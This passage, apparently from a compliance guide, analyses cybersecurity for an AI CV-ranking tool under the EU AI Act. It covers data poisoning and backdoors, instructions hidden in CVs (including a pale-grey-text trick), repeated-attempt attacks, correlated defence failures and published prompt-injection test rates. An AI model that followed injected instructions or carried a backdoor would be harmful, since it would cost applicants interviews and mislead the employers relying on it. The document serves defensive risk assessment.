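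Recruiters should not rely on the model's explanation either. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, all 93 attacks that reversed a decision also introduced a problem in the justification. For example, a model that had correctly recorded a requirement as "not met" changed this to "met" and gave reasons. When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. This suggests it would be useful to automatically compare the stated reasons with the CV and alert a recruiter if they conflict. An attacker who knew about this check might try to keep the reasons consistent with the CV, and the study did not test attackers who adapt.

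In the most informative kind of review, recruiters score a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking, and the company then compares their scores with the ranking. The sample should include both ends of the list, because an attack may push strong applicants down or weak ones up. If 1% of the applications contain an error that a recruiter would recognise, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Reviewing 300 applications at three minutes each takes 15 hours.

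Blind review could also bring threat C within the company's limit, which requires halving the remaining 0.2% yearly chance that the attack affects 10,000 people or more. The attack affects that many because nobody notices it for a year. If the company noticed it within two months, only about 8,300 people would be affected, so detecting it that early at least half the time would be enough.

Suppose 2% of the applications that the altered model ranks at the top don't belong there, and a recruiter recognises half of those. A blind sample of 70 top-ranked applications over two months would then have about a 50.5% chance of including a recognisable case, just enough to meet the limit. The company should check several hundred, because every ranking model makes some mistakes even when nobody has altered it, and one odd result would not prove tampering.

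Blind review is less likely to expose threat B, because experienced recruiters disagree about borderline candidates anyway. To notice a small advantage, the company would have to compare blind scores with the tool's scores for each agency over many applications. Review also fails when recruiters are too busy to do it, as in a hiring rush.

### Logging and recovery

When a check raises an alarm, the company has to find out which rankings were wrong. For each application, it should keep the original file, the text the model received, the model version, the extracted qualifications, the score and any change by a recruiter. Roy and colleagues recommend recording assessments separately from authorised exceptions. Otherwise, a candidate whom a manager excused from a requirement looks the same in the log as one the model wrongly judged to meet it.

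The log has to survive the attack it records, so the company can send copies to a separate system where even an administrator of the ranking tool can add entries but not change or delete them. The log is also a target for thieves because it contains applicants' personal data. The company should encrypt it, restrict who can read it and delete entries it no longer needs.

Going back to an earlier model is the fastest response to poisoning, but that model has to be clean. If the company retrains every month and notices the poisoned feedback after two months, last month's version may contain the same backdoor. The company should therefore keep versions for considerably longer than it expects an attack to go unnoticed. It can then use the provenance records to identify which versions were trained on the suspicious agency's data.

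Retraining from a clean version of the model without the suspicious data is slower than continuing to train the corrupted model on clean data, but more dependable. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged, and they could not explain the pattern. A company that doesn't know how the attacker poisoned the data can't tell when the backdoor has gone.

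Recovery also has to include the affected applicants. The company can rank their applications again and tell employers which candidates they may have overlooked. This may repair the harm if the job is still open, but it can't if someone else already has the job, so each week cut from detection time matters more than a faster rollback.

### The measures for each class of attack

The table applies these measures to the ranking tool, using the five classes and five verbs of Article 15(5). Each cell lists one main measure, but a real file would contain more.

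| Attack class | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Cap the number of training examples per agency and recruiter | Compare old and new versions on the same applications | Suspend retraining and restore a clean version | Remove the corrupted examples and retrain | Use the median of versions trained on separate groups |
| Model poisoning | Verify the publisher's signature | Compare rankings with recruiters' blind scores | Take the model out of use and rank by hand | Replace the component and repeat the adaptation | Let the model extract qualifications only |
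| Evasion | Pass on only visible text | Compare the page image with the extracted text | Send the CV to a recruiter | Correct the extraction program and rank again | Process each CV separately |
| Confidentiality attacks | Train with differential privacy | Look for series of nearly identical CVs | Block the account | Close the route and retrain without exposed records | Limit queries and show broad bands |
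| Model flaws | Test equivalent CVs in different languages and layouts before release | Monitor score differences between such groups | Send affected applications to recruiters | Retrain or replace the model | Cap the points that any one item can add |

Extracting only visible text and processing each CV separately cost little and work even against tricks the company has never seen. Looking for nearly identical CVs is less reliable because it depends on guessing how a thief will behave. The weakest cell is "resolve" for confidentiality attacks, because retraining without someone's record protects that record from future queries but doesn't take back what a thief has already learned. For personal data, the company should therefore spend more on prevention, starting with leaving out of the training data anything the ranking doesn't need, such as names, addresses and dates of birth.

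## How much do several layers protect together?

The company now has several layers of defence against each class of attack. If the layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, so three mediocre layers make a strong defence. In practice, layers often miss the same attacks. In a 2026 test, two AI filters together protected only about as well as 1.3 independent layers, while an AI filter combined with fixed rules protected about as well as two. Developers' own results also vary widely, with added safeguards stopping nearly every attack in one setting and making almost no difference in another. Because the number of layers is a poor guide to protection, the company has to find out how many of the attacks that get past its existing layers a new one would stop.

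### Multiplying the miss rates

Defence in depth means arranging several measures so that an attack which passes one can still be stopped or contained by another. The Joint Research Centre's scientists recommended combining measures, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "nobody says what a layer is worth". The basic formula is simple. If layer *i* misses a share *mᵢ* of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that passes all *n* layers is

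*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*.

Suppose 100 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs. A filter that looks for instructions misses 20% of these CVs, the ranking model follows the instructions in 10% of those that reach it, and recruiters overlook 25% of the resulting wrong rankings. Together, the three layers let through 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005 of the attempts, or one every two years on average.

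Suppose that 5 of the 100 attempts are of a kind no layer catches. They might be written in a language that the recruiters can't read and that the filter's and the model's security training didn't cover. The other 95 still produce about 0.5 successful attempts a year, but all 5 of these get through as well, so the total rises to about 5.5, eleven times as many as before. Improving the layers against ordinary attempts would barely help, since halving all three miss rates for the 95 would only reduce the total from 5.5 to 5.1.

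The company could easily overlook this problem if it tested each layer separately. Suppose the miss rates of 20%, 10% and 25% were averages over all 100 attempts, including the 5 that no layer catches. About 5.2 attempts would then get through, although each layer's test result would be the same as in the first calculation. Separate results only establish that the total is between zero and 10. It can't exceed 10 because the best layer misses only 10, and it would be zero if at least one layer caught each attempt.

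For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero if they are independent. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, independent layers together miss 2% of attacks. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 3.2%, and 0.3 raises it to 5.6%, almost three times the independent figure.

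A layer also counts only against attacks it can affect. Checking the publisher's signature on the model misses 100% of instructions hidden in the input, so multiplying by that miss rate leaves the combined rate unchanged. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared single defences with a full set on five categories of attack from OWASP's list for language models. A refusal filter alone stopped attempts to get around the model's restrictions and to extract its system prompt. Only the full set stopped the model from taking actions it should not take.

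In the same test, usage limits appeared to prevent leaks of sensitive data, but this was partly a coincidence. The test sent all its attacks one after another from the same address, so the limits blocked some of them regardless of their content. An attacker who sent one request a day might never have reached the limit.

A low miss rate protects less when an attacker can try repeatedly, as in the earlier example of 500 applicants. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone applying for one job gets only one try, but a coaching firm with 200 customers gets 200 and can sell the trick that worked to everyone else.

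### Why layers fail together

People often picture defence in depth as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this picture to examine whether AI safety techniques share their failures. Multiplying the layers' miss rates to estimate their combined protection assumes that the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several layers fail together because they share a weakness.

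Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having several people write the same program independently and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

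Twenty-three of the programs each gave the right results in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Much of the overlap came from different people making the same mistakes. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson got surprisingly similar answers when they asked which parts of the task had been hardest. They also suggested that testing might leave a larger proportion of shared faults, because it tends to remove the unusual ones. This could plausibly happen with CV filters too. Once a developer has fixed the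 misses that testing reveals, the remaining ones may be those that other developers also failed to find.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded that the benefit of multiple versions may be smaller than multiplication predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

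Shared weaknesses matter more as the layers improve. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of one component's failures that also affect the others. Suppose it is 20% for two equally good filters. If each misses 10% of attacks, about 2.6% get past both, instead of the 1% expected if the filters failed independently. If each misses only 1%, about 0.21% get past both instead of 0.01%, which is about 21 times as many.

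The ranking tool could have such common causes in several places. If the company used the same family of language models for the filter and the ranking, a sentence that the filter misclassifies would probably also mislead the ranking model. If it bought two filters from different developers, both might have been trained on the same public collections of attacks and miss any attacks not in them. Repeatedly hardening one model doesn't create a second layer either. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares this to putting sprinkles on a doughnut, which still has a hole.

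Recruiters who see only the model's summary of each CV can also be fooled by an attack that fools the model. If a hidden instruction changes the summary as well as the score, the 25% miss rate from the first example might rise to 100%, and 2 attempts a year would get through instead of 0.5.

### Measuring how far filters overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for AI agents, which can do serious damage with a single action, such as deleting a database. The test used 560 proposed actions that a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

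The patterns missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges each missed 10.5%, and together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(*g*),

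where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When Yang counted an action sent to a human reviewer as not stopped, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the patterns plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers, less than one judge with the patterns.

Using a judge from a different developer helped little. Pairs with a judge from DeepSeek were worth about 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for judges from a single developer. For the ranking tool, this suggests that comparing the extracted text with the visible page would add more protection than a second language model that looks for instructions.

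A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. Yang extended the patterns with a package of rules for cloud services, which cut their miss rate when used alone by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the package caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges, so it added no protection to those groups.

Even when layers fail independently, their combined protection depends on how much each one catches. The original patterns missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud services. A layer with that miss rate still lets through about half of what the other layer misses.

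The results also depend on what happens to cases a layer cannot decide. One judge referred such cases to a human. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if Yang counted all of these referrals as caught, and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The company should use the lower figure only if recruiters review the referred CVs. They may not do so in a hiring rush, so the higher figure is more realistic then.

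Yang's data showed no detectable correlation between the patterns and the judges, but were too few to establish independence. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. The company needs less certainty, so its task is easier. By the same arithmetic that gave the figure of 600 years without a successful attack, about 600 representative test attacks without a success would put the combined miss rate below 0.5%. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million such tests.

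Yang's test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defence, and adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences. Even an accurate combined miss rate can mislead when attackers adapt, because it applies to a particular mix of attacks. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 attempts were of a kind no layer catches. If the applicants learn which kind, all 100 attempts may be of that kind next year.

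### What developers' tests show

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports its security tests in system cards, documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the success rate of prompt injection with and without added safeguards. In coding and computer use, meaning work through a graphical screen, the added layer consisted of probes that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions as well. These are the results for models using extended reasoning:

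| Setting and model | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
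| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |

The browser results are the best evidence here that layers can work. About three in ten attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 without safeguards, and practically none succeeded once the safeguards were added. Combining an input check with an action check may explain why the results were so much better in this setting than in the others, but the attacks and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't prove it.

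The coding results show that the value of a layer depends on the defences already in place. The probes removed about two thirds of the successful attempts against Opus 5 but almost none against Mythos 5, where successes fell from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000 attempts. The increase from 8 to 11 scenarios could easily be chance. The simplest explanation is that the probes also missed most of the few attacks that succeeded against Mythos 5.

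Anthropic says the two browser layers "fail independently" because an attack has to defeat both, but that would also be true of layers that always fail together. To show independence, Anthropic would have to report how often each layer misses attacks on its own and how often both miss them. For the browser, it reports only the combined result. The layers check different things at different points, which is a good reason to expect less overlap in what they miss, but it isn't a measurement. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but if these were a random sample of real situations, that result would still be consistent with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of situations.

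Some added layers have achieved very little. In an earlier browser test with 100 attempts per scenario, Anthropic found that its original safeguards reduced successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Improved safeguards reduced them to 1.4%, although a diagram of the defences would show both versions as the same extra layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same unevenness when they tested seven safeguards around an older open model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A separate model that classifies requests and answers reduced this to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no detectable difference. Against a second kind of attacker, the best safeguard let through 19% of attacks. Multiplying the separate results underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the combined system in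 every comparison with enough data to tell.

Tests with repeated attempts complicate the earlier calculation, because real attempts aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts, VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 from its system card, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers two newer models. The last column shows what independent attempts would have produced:

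| Model | One attempt | More attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Attackers did worse than they would have if each attempt had an independent chance of success, because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others are quickly broken. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the harder scenarios, so the next attempt is less likely to work. Two layers that miss the same attacks protect less together than they would if their failures were independent. A company can't assume independence between attempts or between layers, and the two errors don't reliably cancel out.

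Repeated attempts still helped attackers. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. The setting made more difference than the added safeguards, since VentureBeat reports that the same model without them resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

Results for direct attacks by a user may also be too optimistic for the ranking tool, because applicants reach the model through documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injection rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6 models, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

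However, a newer model can be less secure. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for quietly reporting that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. The company behind the ranking tool therefore has to retest the combined layers whenever it changes the model, even if the new model is better at everything else.

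### The case against more layers

False alarms add up in much the same way as protection. If layer *i* wrongly flags a share *fᵢ* of honest CVs, and the false alarms are independent, at least one layer flags a share of 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *fₙ*). If the company receives 50,000 honest applications a year and runs two filters that each flag 2% of them, 1,980 are flagged. A third filter with the same false alarm rate would raise this to 2,940. If each check takes three minutes, recruiters would spend another 48 hours a year on checks.

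Whether the third filter is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it stops. If the first two filters let through 2 of 100 attempts in a year and the third catches 75% of those, it stops 1.5 attacks and flags 640 honest applicants for each one. If it mostly misses the same attacks as the others and catches only 10% of the remainder, it flags 4,800 honest applicants for each attack it stops.

The formula can also underestimate false alarms. For the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed combined, it predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the system refused 83%. Some of those requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users should see far fewer refusals. Testing each layer separately would still have missed much of the problem.

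Large developers face the same trade-off with their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, so the classifiers still block some harmless uses. A user whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it, but delays in the ranking tool can harm applicants as well as inconvenience the company, because an applicant whose CV is waiting in a queue may lose the job before anyone reads it.

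Every layer is also one more piece of software that can fail or be attacked. A program that converts CVs into images has to open files from strangers, and a flaw in it could give an attacker access to the server. Yang notes that an attacker who controls the text a language model judges can also target the model itself. Knight and Leveson mention that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail.

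People may also rely on a new layer and become less careful. Suppose a filter misses 20% of hidden instructions and recruiters overlook 25% of the resulting wrong rankings, so 5 of 100 attempts succeed. The company adds a second filter that catches half of what reaches it, and expects only 2.5 to succeed. If the recruiters hear about the new filter and begin to overlook 60% of the wrong rankings, 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6 attempts succeed, and the tool is less secure than before.

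A long list of failed attacks can create the same false confidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He accepts that training models against injection makes attacks much harder, but advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Detection and time

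The objections apply most strongly to a layer that resembles the existing ones and only tries to block attacks. A different kind of layer can be useful even if attackers get past it, because it may reveal the attack or limit how long it lasts. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, places classifiers around them, and later detects and disrupts abuse. The detection can find patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as one account trying hundreds of variations.

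Repeated attempts then become risky for the attacker. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of success and a 2% chance of alerting the company, which then blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is about 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%. Without detection, that chance was 63% after 200 tries and would have kept rising. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, in which attackers get many attempts without any risk of being caught. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who practises on a private copy of the model or uses a new identity for every application.

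Earlier discovery also limits the harm from attacks that continue until someone notices, as with blind review and the tampered component. If a comparison of the agencies' results revealed the poisoned feedback in threat B after two weeks instead of two months, the attack would affect about 1,900 people instead of 8,000. This reduces the expected number of people harmed about as much as preventing three quarters of such attacks would. The comparison doesn't depend on recognising the agency's phrase, so it may work when the filters on the training data have failed.

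With hidden instructions, by contrast, a candidate can lose an interview within a day because of a wrong ranking, so blocking the attack matters more than discovering it later. The company should therefore decide for each threat whether a new layer is meant to stop the attack, reveal it or limit its effects, and judge the layer by how well it does that.

### Deciding whether to add another layer

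A new layer is worth adding if the harm it prevents from attacks that get past the existing layers is greater than the harm it causes through false alarms and other side effects. The formula by Alotaibi and Ahmed supports the first half of this test. If the existing defence misses a share *m* of attacks and the new layer stops a share *s* of those, the gain is *m* × *s*. The formula doesn't use the new layer's success rate against all attacks.

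To estimate *s*, the company can collect attacks that got past its existing layers, in testing or in use, and run only those through the new layer. Even a small collection is useful. If a proposed filter stops none of 20 representative attacks, the company can be 95% confident that it would stop fewer than 14% of such attacks.

Take the example in which 5.5 attempts a year get through, mostly because of a language that the existing layers don't handle. The company compares a second AI filter with a program that checks whether the extracted text matches the visible page. Suppose each successful attack costs one better candidate an interview, and recruiters wrongly reject 1 in 200 of the honest applicants whose CVs a layer flags:

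| | Second AI filter | Comparison with the visible page |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attacks stopped when tested alone | 90% | 50% |
| Share stopped among those that now get through | 10% | 60% |
| Candidates spared per year | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| Honest CVs flagged per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Honest applicants wrongly rejected per year | 5 | 0.5 |

The AI filter would harm about nine times as many people as it helped, although it looks much better when tested alone. The comparison spares more than six times as many people as it harms, because it can detect hidden text in any language. The company should add the comparison and leave out the filter, even if the filter is free.

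The company should then test all the layers together again, with the recruiters working as they normally do, because layers can interfere with each other and people may become less careful. It should also consider whether changing an existing layer, such as by training the first filter on the missing language, would achieve the same result.

Even if the company passes this test, the remaining risk still has to be acceptable under Article 9. If that risk is too high and no available layer would stop a useful share of the attacks that still get through, the company has to redesign the tool.

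## How does a provider show that the protection is enough?

A provider shows that its protection is enough with a written file that links each risk to the measures against it, the test results and the reasons for accepting any remaining risk. For a recruitment tool, nobody outside the company has to check that file before the tool goes on sale. Neither the AI Act nor the public part of the draft cybersecurity standard sets a minimum test score, so the provider sets its own. Even a good result applies only to attackers like those in the test.

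### What the file has to contain

Article 9(8) requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the same wording. The company behind the ranking tool must therefore decide what to measure and which result counts as a pass before it sees any results, and the simplest way to prove it did so is a dated record of those decisions.

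The Commission may offer little help with cybersecurity metrics. Article 15(2) requires it to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't name cybersecurity.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance clearly enough for an authority to assess it. Under Annex IV, this includes the cybersecurity measures, the risk management system, the test methods and metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, but must meet the same security requirements.

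The CEN-CENELEC draft on AI cybersecurity has documentation headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. These roughly follow the order of the risk assessment, so a reader could trace one threat through the whole file and easily spot if it had measures but no test.

Employers see only the part of the evidence that is in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these instructions must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, the company should warn employers that its results assume recruiters look at the original CVs, which recruiters may not do in a hiring rush. Dishonest recruiters can read the instructions too, so the company should report how often attacks succeeded without explaining how to repeat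 them.

### The tests in the draft standard

The draft has headings for several kinds of cybersecurity test. DIN sells the full English text of the CEN-CENELEC draft from €149.80, and the free sample contains the headings but not the requirements under them. For the ranking tool, the tests might look like this:

- In poisoning resistance testing, the company poisons a copy of its own training data. It adds an unusual phrase to 50 strong applications, the most that its cap allows from one agency, and retrains a copy of the model. It then checks whether weak CVs score higher with the phrase than without it. Because an attacker could register several agencies, the company repeats the test with more than one.
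- In adversarial testing, it manipulates CVs and compares each result with the result for the original CV.
- In confidentiality testing, it gives a tester 500 applications from the training data and 500 similar ones that were not in it, and asks which are which. If the model has differential privacy with *ε* = 1, a tester who wrongly accuses 5 of the outsiders should correctly identify no more than about 14 of the others on average. A much higher number would show that something is wrong with the privacy protection, but a low number wouldn't prove the guarantee.
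- In model or algorithm exploitation testing, it looks for flaws that someone could use, such as erratic scores for CVs that switch between two languages.
- In composite and red-team testing, people play the attacker and combine methods. They might use a recruiter's login to find out which phrases raise scores, then plant those phrases through an agency.

None of the test headings mentions prompt injection, although the draft defines it. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", and a hidden paragraph may be too large to count. A provider that followed the headings and this definition literally could leave out the most common attack on the ranking tool. It should still include hidden text in its adversarial or red-team tests.

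The draft's section on adversarial testing includes a heading on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The ranking tool's model is public, so the company should assume that attackers have a copy. It should also run some tests with people who know how the defences work. If these testers fail to get past the defences, that is better evidence of protection than a failure by someone who knows nothing about the tool.

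### "Objective criteria" without numbers

According to its scope, the CEN-CENELEC draft includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but the introduction, scope and published definitions contain no numerical threshold. The section on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as the next clause, so it takes up less than a page. That leaves little room for separate limits for each attack and each kind of system, though the draft could contain numbers elsewhere. As of early December 2026, public commentary on the draft showed no sign of a threshold either. A shorter abstract on DIN's website does not mention objective criteria.

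Criteria can be objective without being numerical. For instance, one criterion in the standard could be whether the testers used attacks that the developers had never seen, which has a yes-or-no answer. The promise is also consistent with the companion draft on risk management, in which CEN-CENELEC lets the provider set acceptable levels of risk. The cybersecurity standard would set the criteria for judging whether a measure works, and the provider would decide how much risk may remain.

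When a technique is not reasonably attainable, the cybersecurity draft allows an alternative that the provider justifies in its documentation. For example, if differential privacy made the ranking too inaccurate, the company could limit queries and show broad score bands instead. It could then repeat the confidentiality test to see how much the tester can still find out.

The public wording does not require the alternative to protect as well as the original technique. The AI Act is stricter about common specifications, technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The company would be wise to aim for equivalence under the standard too, because an authority will probably ask about it and Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

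### What a test result supports

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but studies count success differently. In the CV-screening tests by Mu and colleagues, an attack counted as successful if it improved the candidate's rating at all. For the ranking tool, a better measure is whether a manipulated CV gets an interview when the original would not have, because that is when another applicant is harmed.

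The rate also depends on how much the attackers know, how long they work and how often they may try. A company that reported only the 4.7% rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, and not the 63% for 100 attempts, would leave out information an authority needs to interpret the result.

A test in which every attack fails does not show that the success rate is zero. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

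*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With *n* = 600, the bound is the 0.5% mentioned earlier. One success raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The formula requires independent tests, which are easy to overcount. Suppose the company tests 20 tricks in 30 wordings each. If the wording makes no difference, these count as 20 tests, not 600, and the bound is about 14%. The same problem affects poisoning tests. Scoring 200 CVs with one retrained model shows precisely how that model behaves, but it is only one test of whether poisoning works. To show that fewer than 5% of such poisoning attempts succeed, the company would have to poison and retrain the model about 60 times without one attempt succeeding.

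Even with independent tests, the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same mix as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose 0.1% of possible wordings of a hidden text would fool the tool. A test of 600 random wordings has a 55% chance of finding none that work, and the resulting bound of 0.5% would be correct. But an attacker who tries 3,000 wordings on a private copy has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then use that wording in every CV and succeed nearly every time, as long as the copy behaves like the real tool.

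Red-team tests are better evidence about such attackers, but the sample size is the number of teams, not the number of attempts. If three independent teams each spend two weeks on the tool and fail, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance that a similar fourth team would succeed is 63%. The company should therefore report how much effort failed, for instance "three teams, two weeks each, full knowledge of the design", rather than a success rate.

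A published test of the language model alone is also weak evidence. Nolte and colleagues point out that machine learning research mostly concerns models. The company, however, has to secure the whole tool, including the text extraction, the scoring formula and the recruiters' checks.

### A worked justification

The following entry from the company's file covers text that applicants hide in their CVs. The results are invented, but the expected number of attempts comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, who found hidden content in about 1% of real CVs.

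| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | About 500 applicants a year hide text. Without measures, 20 better candidates a year lose an interview. |
| Limits set before testing | At 95% confidence, at most 5 candidates a year lose an interview to hidden text, and at most 5 honest applicants lose one because of the measures. |
| Measures chosen | The tool passes on only visible text and processes each CV separately. The model extracts qualifications and a fixed formula scores them. Recruiters see the original CV before they invite anyone. |
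| Measure rejected | An AI filter that looks for instructions |
| Test with manipulated CVs | 1 success in 600 |
| Test with honest CVs | No interview lost in a year's 50,000 applications |
| Red-team test | Two testers who knew the design found no reliable method in ten days each |
| Remaining risk | Up to 4 candidates a year lose an interview to hidden text, and up to 3 honest applicants because of the measures |
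| Accepted by | The managing director |

The company mixed the manipulated CVs into ordinary batches so that recruiters would handle them as usual. With one success in 600 tests, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.79%, or about 4 people a year at 500 attempts. Two successes would have raised the upper bound to about 5.2 people a year, and the tool would have failed. If a tool fails narrowly, the company should not run another 600 tests and report only the better set, because repeating a test until it passes defeats the purpose of the limit.

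An earlier version of the tool failed in a first round of red-team testing, when a tester used very pale grey text that the extraction program could read but recruiters overlooked. The company changed the program to ignore text with too little contrast. It then hired new testers and wrote 600 new manipulated CVs, because the old ones would have shown only that the tool could resist tricks the company already knew.

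The test with honest CVs had to be much larger. If the company had checked 3,000 honest CVs and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 0.1%, or 50 people a year among 50,000 applicants. Instead, it ran all of the previous year's applications through the tool with and without the new measures, and recruiters examined every case where the difference affected an invitation. Most of this work was automatic, and finding no errors in 50,000 applications lowers the upper limit to 3 people a year.

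The company rejected the AI filter because, as in the earlier comparison, it would do more harm than good. Its false alarms would deny 5 honest applicants a year an interview, which would use up the whole allowance. During development, the filter also caught only 2 of 20 manipulated CVs that had got past the other measures. Even if 4 attacks a year get through those measures, the filter would spare only about 0.4 candidates a year.

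The number of attempts is the least certain figure in the entry. The limit of 5 people holds up to about 630 attempts a year, so the company should count the CVs in which it finds hidden text and reconsider its decision if the total approaches that number. The red team had only two testers, so the upper bound on a similar tester's chance of success is 78%, and the company can't claim that skilled attackers will fail. It relies instead on the design to limit a successful attacker to claiming false qualifications, which recruiters can check.

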